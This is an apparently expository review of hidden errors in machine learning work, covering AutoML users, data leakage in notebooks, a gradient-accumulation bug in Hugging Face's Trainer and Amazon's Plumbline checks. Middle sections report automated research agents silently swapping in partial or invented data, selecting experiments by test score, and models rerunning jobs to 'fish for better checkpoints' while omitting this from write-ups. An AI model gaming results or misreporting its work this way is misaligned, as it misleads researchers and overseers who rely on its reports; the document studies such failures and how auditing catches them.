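People who use AutoML at work appear to be warier than the students. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 such users, who had an average of five years' experience in machine learning. A data scientist at a travel company said the software detects "target leakage", where an input gives away the answer, only if that input is almost perfectly correlated with the answer. He had to find weaker leaks himself. Another user got a model with a reported accuracy of 94%, but the accuracy was nowhere near that when his team tried it themselves. They spent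 a couple of hours trying to inspect the model, and he eventually went back to building models by hand.

Both men knew enough to doubt the tool. Several others manually built a second model to compare with the automated one, and some of the 19 users in Sun, Song and colleagues' *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) also validated the results by hand. These checks could catch a fault in the tool if the second model doesn't share it. If both models use the same contaminated data, their results will agree but be wrong.

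Visibility alone did not satisfy the professionals either. One of Xin's interviewees gave his tool the highest mark for transparency because he could log every step and inspect every design it tried. But he still had no idea what the resulting network was doing and did not want to put his name to it.

The interviews also contain evidence in favour of abstraction. Users told Xin and colleagues that standard procedures led to fewer errors and made models easier to reproduce. One ran AutoML as a quick check on data he had prepared by hand, and went back to the data if the software found anything odd. Six said they had learned something about models from the record of what the software had tried. These are users' own impressions, and the researchers did not count errors with and without the tool. Nearly all the interviewees had formal training or research experience in machine learning, so the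 beginners who might be most at risk are largely missing from this research.

### Coding agents as another layer

A coding agent adds another layer of abstraction above the Trainer and AutoML. The user describes a training job in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks and reports back.

A call to Hugging Face's Trainer with the same settings does the same thing each time, and Hugging Face documents the defaults. But a coding agent might choose a different learning rate each time, and no manual lists its choices. However, an agent leaves behind code that the user can read, which an AutoML service may not. Whether the agent's choices stay hidden therefore depends largely on how much of its work the user reads.

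Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly used them to write tests and check the code. Agents may run correctness checks that a busy person would skip, but a model that misinterprets the task when writing the code may repeat the mistake when writing the tests.

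### Hidden errors in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such errors in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole machine learning study and write the paper. The researchers invented a task in which a model must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers before.

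For one test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would mean that something was wrong. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data provided or made up its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change. The AI Scientist's papers did not always mention it either.

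Luo and colleagues could spot the impossible scores because they had set the maximum achievable score themselves. A researcher working on a real problem rarely knows this maximum and might mistake a score of 97% for a breakthrough.

Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment to pursue or report. Each system chose among five candidate experiments, first with their real test scores and then with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist chose that candidate 82% of the time with the real scores and 31.5% of the time after the reversal. It never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but did so almost half the time afterwards. Choosing by test score favours experiments that scored well on the test by chance, so the reported score will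 tend to be too high.

The researchers then tested how much an auditor needs to see to detect flaws. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and inserted flaws by hand where the systems had not produced enough. A language model judged each project, first from the finished paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | With logs and code |
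|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would give 50%. The paper alone was therefore almost useless to the auditor, and adding the underlying record made a large difference. This is the most direct evidence so far for concealment, because the flaws stayed the same and only the amount of visible detail changed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that in automated research, an AI reviewer's verdict could not be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who could see the underlying files uncovered three kinds of failure.

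It is uncertain how far the result applies to people. The auditor was a language model that was told what to look for and read everything it received. A person with the same logs might not open them. Even with the full record, Luo and colleagues' auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that were sound.

Newer models are far more capable than those used in that study, but they still overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their techniques with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

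Both models nonetheless reported gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Scores vary a little between runs even when nothing changes, so the best of several will look like progress. If the variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten identical runs will be about $1.5\sigma$ above the average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

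Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully. The reruns were plain in the transcripts, but a reader who relied on the write-up would have missed them. A high-level library can also leave out important details, but it does not normally produce an argument that the experiment succeeded.

Good benchmark scores offer limited reassurance about this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks of AI research mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Silent failures are most dangerous on tasks where no automatic check will reject a wrong answer.

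### The missing experiment

Shen and Tamkin randomized tool use but tested understanding with a quiz. Kaur and colleagues planted faults but had no group without a tool. Luo and colleagues varied what the auditor could see but used a machine as the auditor. None of them tested the hypothesis directly, which would require two groups to look for the same planted faults, one using an explicit training loop and the other a single call to the Trainer.

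For such a test, researchers could recruit people who train models for a living and randomly assign them to the two groups. Both versions would run the same job with the same settings. The researchers would plant faults that either version can contain, such as wrong labels, test examples in the training data, or a learning rate ten times too high. They would then ask each participant whether the results were ready to send to a colleague. They would not ask about each fault, as in Kaur's study, because participants could learn where to look from the questions, and people get no such hints in real training runs.

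The main outcome would be the share of planted faults that people identify before they approve the results. Some jobs should contain no fault, because a participant who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For example, Luo's auditor, working from the paper alone, flagged 47% of the flawed projects but also 44% of the sound ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose one group catches 60% of faults and the other 40%. If each person faces a single fault, researchers would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Giving each person several jobs would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because a careful person tends to be careful every time.

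Researchers would also have to make sure that participants stay with the tool they were given. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

A third group could hand the job to a coding agent. Half would receive only the agent's summary, and the other half would also receive the code and logs, which would repeat Luo's comparison with human auditors. If the code and logs made little difference, the researchers could use the screen recordings to distinguish people who never opened those files from people who opened them but did not understand them.

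Data leakage would be a good fault to start with. It can occur under any of these tools, and it makes the results look better, so people have little reason to investigate.

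## How does test data leak into training through convenient interfaces?

Data leakage is the use of information from the test data while building a model. A test score should estimate how well the model will do on new data. Leakage usually makes the score too high, so the model does worse in use than its owner expects.

### Forms of leakage

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that finds three forms of leakage by analyzing code. The program doesn't cover two other forms because finding them requires knowing what the data mean.

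| Form | What happens | Can code analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Test rows, or copies of them, are also in the training data | Yes |
| Repeated testing | Someone scores several models on the same test data and keeps the best | Yes |
| Preprocessing | A preparation step draws on the test rows as well as the training rows | Yes |
| Labels hidden in features | An input column gives away the answer | No |
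| Wrong split | Rows that depend on each other land on both sides of the split | No |

Typing the wrong variable name can be enough to make training and test data overlap. Overlap also happens when someone copies rows of a rare class to balance a dataset and splits the data afterwards, because copies of the same row can then end up in both sets. With language models, it happens when benchmark questions turn up in the training data. To avoid repeated testing, developers usually compare models on a third portion of the data, called validation data, and use the test data once at the end. The AI Scientist instead chose experiments by their test scores.

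*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives examples of the two forms that code analysis misses. In one study, a model predicted whether patients had hypertension from inputs that included whether they took drugs for hypertension. In another, a model was said to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test data contained observations of the same patients. The code in both cases could look correct, because a program can't determine from a column's name that the column would be unavailable or useless when the model makes real predictions.

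### Finding a pattern in random numbers

Yang and colleagues illustrate preprocessing leakage with a short program that uses scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. The library's own guide, scikit-learn's *common pitfalls*, has almost the same example. The program does five things:

1. It generates 200 rows of data, each with 10,000 random numbers (the features).
2. It gives every row a random label, 0 or 1.
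3. It keeps the 25 features that best separate the two labels, using `SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X, y)`.
4. It splits the rows into 150 for training and 50 for testing.
5. It trains a classifier on the 150 rows and scores it on the 50.

The labels are unrelated to the features, so no model should average better than 0.5 accuracy. The program reports 0.76, or 38 correct answers out of 50. Guessing would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so luck in the final test is a poor explanation for the score.

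The fault is in step 3. For each feature, the selector compares the average among rows labelled 0 with the average among rows labelled 1. The true difference is zero, but with about 100 rows in each class the two averages will differ by chance. The typical size of that difference, in standard deviations of the feature, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

The selector keeps only the 25 most extreme of the 10,000 features, or 0.25%. In those features, the averages differ by at least about 0.43, three times the typical amount. All 200 rows contributed to these accidental differences, including the 50 that later became the test set, so the differences tend to hold in the test rows too. A classifier that learns them from the training rows therefore scores well on the test rows, but would be useless on new rows.

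When scikit-learn splits the data first and selects features using only the training rows, the accuracy drops to 0.5. The selected features still look informative in the 150 training rows, but the pattern does not hold in the test rows, which were not used to select them.

Someone reading step 3 can see that the selector receives the labels, because `y` is in the brackets, but it is harder to see how the selector uses them. According to scikit-learn's *SelectKBest*, the default scoring function takes both the features and the labels, and the user never has to name it. It is also hard to see that some of these labels will belong to the test set. When step 3 runs, `y` is a single list of 200 labels, and 50 of them become test labels one line later. The same call would be correct if the user passed it only the training rows. In either case it returns an ordinary table with 25 columns, so checking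 the shape of the data can't reveal the leak.

The interface hides the default scoring function, which is part of the problem. But the order of the two steps is visible, so a reader who knows the rule could spot the mistake without knowing how the selector works.

### Leakage in public notebooks

Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. Yang and colleagues wrote a program to find out how many public notebooks contain leakage. It traces each dataset through the code without running it.

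The program distinguishes operations that handle each row separately, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, from those that combine rows, such as taking an average or selecting features. Combining rows can carry information from test rows to training rows. The program also marks operations that copy rows. It identifies the training and test data from the functions that receive them, such as `fit` and `predict`. If an operation that combines rows connects the test data to the training data, the program reports preprocessing leakage. If a model's training data share rows with all the data used to score it, the program reports overlap.

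Repeated testing is harder to detect because programmers pass validation data and test data to the same functions, and the code does not show which kind they intended. The program assumes that data scored once are test data and data scored more than once are validation data. It reports a leak when a notebook has no test data under this rule, which can produce false alarms if the final test happens outside the notebook.

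To check the program, one of the researchers looked for leakage by hand in 100 randomly chosen notebooks and consulted a trained data scientist wherever the manual and automatic results disagreed. The program ran on 94 of the notebooks and was right in 262 of 282 cases (three forms of leakage per notebook), or 92.9%. This figure overstates how well it detects leaks, because most notebooks do not contain any given form, and a program that never reported anything would have been right 79% of the time. The program found 40 of the 59 leaks and raised one false alarm.

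In the same check, the researcher at first mislabelled seven of the 100 notebooks, despite looking for leakage and having all the code. That favours the rival explanation, that such faults are hard to find whether or not anything is hidden.

Yang and colleagues then ran the program on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It flagged at least one form of leakage in 29.6% of them. Repeated testing was the most common (18.5%), followed by preprocessing leakage (12.3%) and overlap (6.5%). The overall rate was higher in course assignments (33.0%) and lower in tutorials (16.2%) and notebooks from popular repositories (20.9%). However, a tutorial with leakage may teach the mistake to everyone who follows it.

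In the random-data example, the faulty line is next to the split. In real notebooks with preprocessing leakage, an average of 293 lines separated the step that caused the leak from the step that trained the model on the result. A reader has to remember, several screens later, that a table named something like `X_train` came from data that was processed as a whole before the split. All the code is visible, so the problem is more that readers overlook the leak than that the interface hides it.

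### How much the leaks change results

The count does not measure how much these leaks changed the results. Yang and colleagues re-ran a few of the notebooks and often found little or no difference in accuracy. They had also heard of research teams at large technology companies that accidentally tested models on their training data, which made the results meaningless.

Two more recent studies measured the effect of each leak by running the same analysis with and without it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 datasets, though not all of them for every leak. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used eight. Both measured performance by AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

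| Leak | Average change in AUC, Roth | Average change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features using all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Selecting features using all labels | +0.001 usually, +0.018 with many features per row | +0.019 |
| Replacing each category with its average label, using all rows | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Copies of some test rows in the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 in flexible models | +0.015 |
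| Keeping the best of ten models on the test data | +0.040 | Not tested |

Steps that never use the labels made almost no difference, while feature selection mattered mainly when a dataset had many features relative to its number of rows. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset before selecting features, which helps explain the larger figure. The random-data example has 50 features for every row, so it exaggerates the effect most people would see, although some genetic datasets come close to that ratio.

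The figure for repeated testing can include real improvement, because Roth compared the best of ten models with one picked at random, and the best of ten is often a better model. He estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at 2,000 rows, close to the typical size of his datasets, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows. That estimate assumes that variation between random seeds is pure noise.

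Given these results, much of the 12.3% is probably harmless, since scaling was one of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage. Yang and colleagues found such leakage in a third of the notebooks that scaled their data. Repeated testing is more worrying because it was the most common form of leakage in the notebooks and had the largest average effect in these results, even if some of the warnings were false alarms.

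Neither study covers labels hidden in features in much detail, but Roth did examine wrong splits on 14 datasets with real timestamps, comparing a random split with one that trained only on the past. The random split raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, with increases in 57% of the datasets. A developer who uses only random splits has no way to notice this, because they never make the comparison that would reveal it.

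### Leakage in published research

Even a small inflation matters when a scientific claim depends on one model beating another. Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies claiming that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They traced the advantage to leakage, and it disappeared once they corrected the errors. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with the same kind of fault, and a fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Sharma also tested filling in missing values and found almost no effect, but that experiment used the median of each column, which does not depend on the labels, and more elaborate methods may leak more.

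No reader could have found these errors from the published papers, according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the Princeton University website where Kapoor and Narayanan list affected research. Their 2023 article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest update of the list, from May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The list grew because more reviews were added, so the increase does not show that leakage is becoming more common. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on checked only the text of papers, not the code.

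The list does not record which tools the researchers used, so it cannot be used to link leakage to abstraction. It does show that leakage is older than today's tools, since its earliest entry dates from 2001, years before the first release of scikit-learn. That entry is a review of research on family relations, in which all 15 studies lacked separate test data.

### A pipeline that hides more and leaks less

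A scikit-learn pipeline joins the preparation steps and the model into a single object, which the user can pass to a cross-validation function along with the whole dataset. The function divides the rows into five parts, fits the pipeline on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. The pipeline selects 25 features afresh each time, using only the four training parts. On the random data, this removes the false pattern, and scikit-learn reports an average accuracy of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the five parts.

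Pipelines also prevent a mistake that makes a model look worse than it is. In another of the guide's examples, the programmer scales the training data but forgets to scale the test data. The program runs without an error message, but the model's mean squared error is 62.8, compared with 0.9 when the programmer scales both. A pipeline applies the same scaling to both automatically.

The user of a pipeline sees less of the computation than the writer of the leaky program, but the pipeline does not leak. The function selects features five times, trains five models, and returns only five scores. A programmer could calculate every feature's score by hand before splitting the data, with every step visible, and leak just as much as the one-line selector.

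The more important difference is which operations the interface groups together. The leaky line learns from the data and changes it in one step, before the data is split into training and test rows. A pipeline groups feature selection with the model, so the selector receives only the rows that the model trains on. If the user puts every preparation step inside the pipeline, using the test rows to select features takes extra effort.

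Yang and colleagues found pipelines in only 5.5% of notebooks, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, a higher rate than in notebooks overall. Some users had put only part of the preparation into the pipeline, and others had used it incorrectly. The higher rate doesn't show that pipelines cause leakage, because people who use them probably do more preparation and so have more chances to make a mistake.

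A pipeline also doesn't prevent repeated testing. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) gives the example of a short loop that trains two models and prints the test score of each, leaving the user to report the better one. scikit-learn allows this. Roth's alternative library has one function for scoring models on validation data, which users can call as often as they like, and another for the final test, which stops the program with an error if called twice on the same data. The library also only trains on data from its own splitting function. Users can still get around these checks by splitting the data again in a new session or altering the columns before the split.

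Roth's library hides about as much as scikit-learn and needs about as many lines of code, so comparing the two comes close to varying only the grouping while holding the amount of hiding constant. Roth predicts that people will leak less test data into training with the library, but has not yet tested this.

How much an interface hides therefore seems to be a poor guide to how many leakage mistakes it permits. The hypothesis, however, is about how often people notice their mistakes. A pipeline could still make the remaining leaks harder to notice, because its users no longer handle the intermediate tables where they might have spotted duplicate rows or a suspicious column. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

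### Warnings in the editor

Another approach leaves the interface unchanged and points out leaks while people write code. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) puts Yang's analysis into a plugin for PyCharm, a Python editor. When the user clicks a button, the plugin highlights the lines involved, describes the leak in plain language and offers a "quick fix". *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a version for notebooks in another editor, VS Code, and can also pass the problem to an AI assistant.

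Eight volunteers from one university tried the first version on files that the researchers had selected. They were mostly satisfied, though less so with the quick fixes. Three students tried the second version and were very satisfied. Neither study compared users with people who worked without the plugin, so neither can show whether it helps people notice leakage. The eight volunteers had also just taken an hour-long tutorial on leakage, which might have helped them more than the plugin did. Both teams relied on Yang's accuracy figures instead of testing detection again, so the plugins presumably miss about a third of leaks, as the original program did. A user who gets no warning may therefore assume that the code has no leaks.

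The quick fixes may hide a leak without removing it. For repeated testing, the first version gives the test data a different name each time the code uses them and adds a note to load new data. AlOmar and colleagues suggest that people with this problem "probably just had simple naming mistakes". But if the user loads the same file again under each name, the leak remains and the warning may disappear.

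The second version inserts a placeholder for loading new test data. In Truong and colleagues' example, the corrected code prepares the new data but then scores the model on the unprepared copy. This program would stop with an error because the unprepared copy has too many columns. If the preparation step were scaling instead, the number of columns would match, and the program would run and report the wrong score.

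## Which training faults leave the loss curve looking normal?

Leakage distorts the score people look at after training. During training, they mostly watch the loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. Some faults show up in the curve, for instance as a jump or a plateau, but others leave it falling smoothly even though the model is learning from the wrong numbers.

### An average of averages

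Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update, which should have the same effect as running one large batch. People use it when the large batch does not fit in a processor's memory. Until October 2024, Hugging Face's Trainer and other popular tools produced the wrong result whenever the small batches contained different amounts of text.

A language model's loss is an average over tokens, the words and pieces of words that it learns to predict. Suppose there are $G$ small batches, and batch $k$ contains $m_k$ tokens with a total loss of $S_k$. The correct calculation adds up all the losses and divides once:

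$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k m_k}$$

The faulty code took the average loss of each small batch and then averaged those averages:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{m_k}$$

If one small batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90, their average losses per token are 2.0 and 1.0. Averaging those two figures gives 1.5, but the correct loss is 110/100, or 1.1.

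The error affects the parameters because the program computes the gradient from the same formula. The naive rule gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long batch 1/180, when every token should have a weight of 1/100. A token in the short batch therefore has nine times the influence of one in the long batch. If every small batch has the same number of tokens, the two formulas give the same result, so a test on texts of equal length would not reveal the error.

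Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, measured the effect in Unsloth, the training tool they develop. They used 16 texts per update and split them five ways, from one batch of 16 to 16 batches of one. All five loss curves should have coincided, but the loss was higher with more, smaller batches. A popular explanation was rounding error, though other researchers had found that summing the gradients at higher precision made no difference. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, the curves coincided, which showed that the division had caused the difference.

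The trained weights also differed from those of the full-batch run, by a distance that grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of small batches increased. Rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. Daniel and Michael did not report whether the affected models were worse at any task, so the practical harm is uncertain.

They also offer a proof that the naive rule always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which need not be true of real texts. If the 10 tokens in the example had a total loss of 10 and the 90 tokens a total of 180, the naive rule would still give 1.5, while the correct loss would be 1.9. Someone looking for this bug therefore can't assume that the loss will be too high.

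A Trainer user affected by the bug would have seen an ordinary falling curve. They would have needed a second run on the same data, without accumulation, to notice anything wrong. But Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* advises people to use the technique only when the larger batch does not fit in memory, and anyone following that advice could not have done the second run without a smaller model or shorter texts.

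### Three years from first report to fix

Daniel and Michael credit a researcher they call Zhaofeng with discovering the bug in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Two days after publishing their post, they announced that they had worked with Hugging Face to fix the Trainer, which now counts the tokens in all the small batches before dividing the loss.

The faulty code was public, and some users read it. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who had spent a day and a half on the question asked why the code averaged the gradients instead of adding them. Someone replied that the loss was usually already an average over the batch, and that averaging over the small batches was the natural extension. This is correct only if the small batches are the same size. The user had found and questioned the relevant code, so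 hidden code does not explain why the bug survived this conversation.

People could also make the mistake without the Trainer. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user worked out that the results differed because their own loss took the mean and their texts had different lengths.

Related errors continued to appear after the fix. A GitHub user, sbwww, pointed out that the Trainer still averaged separately across graphics processors, which gives the same wrong weighting when the processors handle different numbers of tokens. *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* reported a much larger loss with accumulation than without it, in a version released after the fix. In May 2026, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the token count, which had included the first token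 of each text even though the model never predicts it. In a text of 100 tokens, that would make the loss about 1% too low.

Similar mistakes can affect the loss that a tool reports without changing the training. Keras, a high-level interface to the TensorFlow library, gave a smaller final batch the same weight as a full one when averaging the loss. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a batch of two data points has an average loss of 10 and a batch of one has a loss of 9. The average should be about 9.67, but Keras reported 9.5. *how to calculate loss correctly*, a company's blog post, describes a Trainer evaluation in which the loss on the same data fell steadily as the batch size rose. Users can easily detect this kind of error by rerunning the evaluation with a different batch size, but they have little reason to do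 so.

Since the fix, users have had a new requirement to understand. Anyone who gives the Trainer a custom loss function must divide the loss by the total number of tokens in all the small batches, a number the Trainer supplies. Otherwise, according to Hugging Face, the Trainer divides by the number of small batches, which brings back the old error if the custom function returns an average. One user, jiosephlee, wrote in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* that "as a lay user" they could not tell what the problem was, and asked what a custom loss function should now do.

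### Checking each part of a run

People found the accumulation bug because they happened to compare two runs that should have matched. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to make such comparisons throughout a training job. The system relies on reference checks, which compare one part of a run with a trusted result that the code under test did not produce.

| Part of the run | What Plumbline compares it with | What it requires |
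|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's official chat template and tokenizer | The same tokens and prediction targets in every row |
| Loaded weights | The released weights | An exact match |
| Resumed run | The state at the moment of saving | A match bit for bit |
| Exported model | The released weights, after a training step with a learning rate of zero | A match bit for bit |
| Loss and optimizer update | A recalculation at higher precision | A match within rounding error |
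| Gradients | The model's own published implementation | A difference close to normal noise |
| Whole run | The published training recipe | Follows the recipe and trains stably |

Before loading the weights, Plumbline fills every parameter with "not a number", so that any parameter the loader skips is obvious afterwards. Another check trains the model with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, so any difference in the exported model must come from the software that converts or saves it.

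Gradients can't match exactly, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. For each component of the model, Plumbline computes the relative error

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient from the framework and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. It also measures how much gradients vary between identical runs and how much they change at lower precision. A component fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger of these two amounts. In runs without a known defect, the error reached at most 3.44 times that amount, and in steps that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times. The margin is narrow, and the second figure covers only defects that the check caught, so smaller ones could get through.

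The reference has to be independent because two versions of the same code can share a fault. Wen and colleagues note that comparing results from two kinds of processor missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in deep learning libraries. Wen and colleagues also argue that tools such as TrainCheck and nnTrace, which compare a run with other training code, may miss a mistake in code that both use for a new model. Plumbline has the same weakness when a framework runs the same implementation that serves as the reference. It also cannot determine whether a model's layers are correct if no trusted implementation exists.

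A coding agent runs most of the process. It reads the documentation, plans the checks, launches the jobs and traces failures to their causes. But it cannot change the rules for passing, which are fixed in each version of Plumbline. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results, and fixed rules give an agent less opportunity to do that. A human reviewer approves the plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. A second agent then reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms it.

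### What Amazon found

In September and October 2026, the team applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five newly released models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

| Problem | Total | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the model's official format | 12 | 11 |
| Layers go wrong when split across processors or run in another configuration | 14 | 6 |
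| Training fails at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates disappear or go to the wrong place | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 |
| Converting the model's format alters it | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 |

The reference checks found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. The agent found two more by reading code, and the whole-run checks found one. The whole-run checks were much better at finding faults with visible symptoms, such as crashes and hangs, and found 20 of those first.

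Which check finds a problem first depends partly on which check runs first, and several reference checks need no training. A better measure of how little a whole run reveals is the number of silent problems in runs that passed their whole-run checks, which was at least 16. Those checks test whether training is stable and follows the recipe, which is roughly what a person might look for in a loss curve. They do not test whether the loss has a sensible value, so an experienced person might have noticed some of the 16.

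The figures don't show how common silent faults are in ordinary training, because Wen and colleagues searched for problems in the new code that new models need. In 28 of the 61 cases, the problem appeared in a part specific to that model, such as an unusual attention layer or weight format. Developers had fixed 42 of the problems or knew about them from public reports. Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only eight of those, and other people had found the remaining 34, though Wen and colleagues do not count the silent ones separately.

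A fault's location has some effect on how hard it is to notice. In 27 cases, the fault was in other software that the framework depends on, most often Megatron-LM or the code that connects new models to it. A user could have read every line of their own program and the framework without seeing the faulty code. But Amazon did not compare users of different tools, so its results show that software can hide a fault, but not whether people would have caught it in a simpler program.

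### Transposed weights

One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, has groups of small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Each expert ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. While loading the model's compressed weights, one framework transposed these matrices in all 32 experts, swapping their rows and columns.

A program usually stops when this happens, because a transposed rectangular matrix has the wrong shape for the multiplication. These matrices were square, so the shapes still fitted and the calculation simply gave different answers. A two-by-two example shows the effect:

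$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the weights loaded correctly, training started at a loss of 1.48, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 23% for the right next token. With the transposed matrices, it started at 17.08, or a probability of about one in 26 million. That is worse than guessing evenly among 200,000 possible tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.2. The faulty run's loss then fell as training adjusted the damaged weights, and the run passed its whole-run checks. The agent found the mistake by reading the conversion code, and the gradient check confirmed it.

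Anyone who saw the first loss and knew roughly what it should be would have noticed this fault at once. Someone using the Trainer with its default settings would be less likely to notice, because it first reports the loss after 500 steps, as an average over those steps. A beginner might also accept a high starting loss because they expect the model to improve.

### A missing stop signal

A chat model trains on whole conversations but should usually learn to write only the replies, so the software uses a loss mask to mark which tokens count towards the loss. Each reply ends with a special token that the model must produce to stop. One framework's mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out that token.

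The missing token contributed nothing to the loss or the gradient, so training did not teach the model to stop. The other tokens still counted, and leaving one out of a 200-token reply has little effect on the average, so the loss falls as usual.

A user might have noticed the fault later, if the model's answers began to run on until they reached the length limit. That symptom could take time to appear, because a released chat model has already learned to stop. The user could have found the fault before training by printing one conversation with the counted tokens highlighted and looking at the end of the reply. Plumbline's data check inspects every row for this fault.

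### Updates too small to survive rounding

Some training options save memory by storing each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an update moves a weight by less than half that distance, the weight rounds back to its old value.

One of Amazon's runs used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.000005. AdamW typically changes each weight by about the learning rate or less at each step. In this format, an update must be at least about 0.00006 to change a weight near 0.02, so an update of 0.000005 has no effect. A thousand such updates in the same direction should move the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its size, but they would leave it unchanged because each step starts again from the same value. An update of 0.000005 can change only weights smaller than about 0.002.

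In a sample of weights that a training step should have changed, Wen and colleagues found that 92% had kept their old values. The loss still looked normal, presumably because the remaining weights could change enough to reduce it.

A user would have seen a memory-saving option and a falling loss curve. They could have compared the weights before and after a step, but would probably not think to do so without knowing how 16-bit numbers round. Showing the number format would not help someone who did not know what it implied, so this fault can persist because users have lost skills as well as because the tool hides details.

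Other faults change the curve, but too little for anyone to notice without a second run. After one interrupted run of GLM-5.3-Flash resumed, the optimizer had lost its step count, which it uses to scale its updates. The loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by no more than 0.02%. Wen and colleagues could tell that 3.7% was abnormal because they had the other runs to compare it with.

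### Silent bugs that people reported

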